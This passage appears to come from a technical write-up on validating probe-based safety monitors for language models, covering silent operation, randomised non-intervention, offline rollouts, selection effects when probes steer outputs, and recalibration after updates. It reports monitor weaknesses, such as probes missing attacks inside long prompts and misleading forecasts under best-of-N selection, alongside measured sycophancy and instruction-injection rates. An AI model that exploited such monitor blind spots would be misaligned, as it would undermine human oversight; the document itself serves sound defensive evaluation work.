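The wrong forecast of 0.90 also scores 0, even after subtracting the outcome variance, because the monitor always blocks the response and we never observe what happens when it is left alone. If the monitor has some chance of taking each action, however, only correct forecasts get the best expected score.

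### Where the labels can come from

A developer has three main ways to find out what happens without intervention.

| Source of labels | Advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Silent operation | Real users and every level of forecast | Any harm goes through |
| Random non-intervention | Outcomes from the live system | Unsuitable for dangerous cases |
| Offline rollouts | Many outcomes from one prefix, even a blocked one | Users and tools may need simulating |

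In silent operation, the monitor records forecasts but takes no action. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system this way on real Claude traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05 percent. These figures show how often the system would affect users, but to measure its accuracy, someone must also label a sample of the conversations, including ones it didn't flag. Other safeguards can stay on during the trial, though they too may prevent some of the outcomes the monitor forecasts. Silent operation also can't show how people will behave once the monitor starts blocking them.

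After launch, the monitor continues to randomly skip intervention in a small share of the cases where the forecast is above the threshold but a mistake would do little harm. Boeken and colleagues describe a method from Chen and colleagues that divides each score by the probability of the action taken, to compensate for some actions being rare.

Suppose the running example grows to 20,000 responses in the same proportions, and the monitor acts on all but 5 percent of the 4,000 responses with a forecast of 0.90. About 160 of the 200 it leaves alone will show the behavior. Giving each of the 160 a weight of 20 yields 3,200 responses with the behavior, and the 16,000 responses below the threshold add 2,800. The estimated base rate is 6,000/20,000, which is the correct 0.30. Without the weights, it would be 0.18.

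The method works only if the developer chooses at random which cases to leave alone and records the probability used for each. If reviewers pick the cases that look safe enough, the sample will contain the mildest ones. The method is too dangerous to use for responses that could help someone build a weapon, and results from low-stakes cases may not apply to those responses.

For dangerous cases, the developer can save the prefix when the monitor intervenes and later run the model from it in isolation. Ten offline rollouts give an estimate of θ and allow the corrections for sampling noise, which a single live outcome does not. Kortukov and colleagues used this kind of resampling to label their training data but consider it too computationally demanding to run during deployment. A developer who needs only a sample of blocked cases can do it later with far less computation. The main uncertainty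 is whether simulated users and tools respond as real ones would. The developer can test this by randomly not intervening on some harmless cases and comparing the live outcomes with offline rates for the same kind of prompt.

### When the probe chooses the response

Some systems use a probe to choose what the model writes, as Kortukov and colleagues did when they steered responses sentence by sentence. A monitor also does this if it regenerates a response until the probe's forecast falls below 0.05. Even a well-calibrated probe can give misleading forecasts for text selected this way.

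Consider an invented case where selection does nothing. Half of all prefixes have a behavior rate of 0.2 and half have a rate of 0.6, whatever sentence comes next. The probe reads each candidate sentence and gives a forecast of 0.30 or 0.50:

| True rate | Chance of a 0.30 forecast | Chance of a 0.50 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Among candidates with a forecast of 0.30, three quarters have a rate of 0.2 and one quarter have a rate of 0.6, so their average rate is 0.30.

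Now the system generates ten candidates and keeps one with the lowest forecast. Even when the true rate is 0.6, at least one of the ten gets a forecast of 0.30 in 94 percent of cases. The chosen sentences therefore nearly always have a forecast of 0.30, but the average behavior rate among those that do is 0.39. The average forecast falls from 0.40 to 0.31, which looks like an improvement, but the behavior is exactly as common as before.

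The chosen candidate's forecast would stay calibrated if the other candidates' forecasts added no information about that candidate. They usually do add information, because candidates from the same prefix share most of their text. For example, if nine of ten forecasts are high, the low one is probably an error. Repeating the selection at every sentence can also produce text unlike anything in the probe's training data.

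Kortukov and colleagues found that steering changed behavior by very different amounts. For the DeepSeek model, choosing the lowest forecasts reduced sycophancy from 69.7 to 13.8 percent, although they discarded 8 percent of the steered responses for not following the answer format. For Qwen3-14B, the rate of following injected instructions fell only from 79.3 to 72.7 percent.

These final rates can't verify the forecasts for the chosen sentences. The researchers trained the probes on what happens when the model continues normally, but during steering the system also selects every later sentence. A forecast of 0.40 after the third sentence could be correct for normal continuations even if steering then reduces the rate to 0.10. To check such forecasts, an evaluator can stop steering after a randomly chosen sentence, sample normal continuations from that point, and compare how often the behavior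 occurs with the forecast made there.

### After the model, the settings or the users change

Weather services face a similar problem when they upgrade their forecasting systems. Richardson describes a test that compared a higher-resolution version of ECMWF's ensemble with its predecessor over 57 winter cases. The new version was more valuable at all four cost-loss ratios shown, from 0.02 to 0.25, but the gain was largest at low ratios, which a single average would not have shown.

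A weather service can test its old and new forecasting models against the same observations, because changing the model doesn't change the weather. Updating a language model, however, changes both its behavior and the activations that the probe reads. Rollouts from the old model are then no longer valid labels, and the old probe's weights may pick out a different feature or none at all.

Changing the temperature causes a less visible problem. The model computes its activations on the prompt before temperature affects the choice of tokens, so a probe that reads only the prompt gives the same forecast at every temperature. Suppose a refusal depends on one choice between two words, and the word that leads to refusal has probability 0.60 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, its odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5^5, or about 7.6, so its probability becomes 0.88, but the forecast stays at 0.60.

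New users can also make a probe unreliable, even if the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues tested a simple linear probe trained on short prompts. It missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of attacks inside very long prompts. Base-rate correction can't fix this, because the probe doesn't score the long attacks like attacks. The earlier test on MATH-500 shows that a probe can also lose its calibration while still ranking cases well, so a good AUROC after a change doesn't show that the probe is still calibrated.

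After any such change, a developer can verify the probe again in four steps:

1. Combine a fixed set of test prompts with a fresh random sample of current traffic.
2. Sample new rollouts under the new settings, and check that the judge still labels them correctly.
3. Score the old probe, a recalibrated version and a retrained one on the same rollouts, and compare them prompt by prompt.
4. Compare forecasts with observed rates on both sides of each threshold in use.

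The last step needs enough prompts near the threshold. By the 3/N rule, 59 independent prompts with one rollout each are just enough to confirm an average rate below 0.05, and only if none shows the behavior. But if the true rate is an acceptable 0.02, at least one prompt will show it 70 percent of the time. The developer should therefore plan for several hundred prompts and repeat the check each week on a smaller sample, since users can change without any update to the model.
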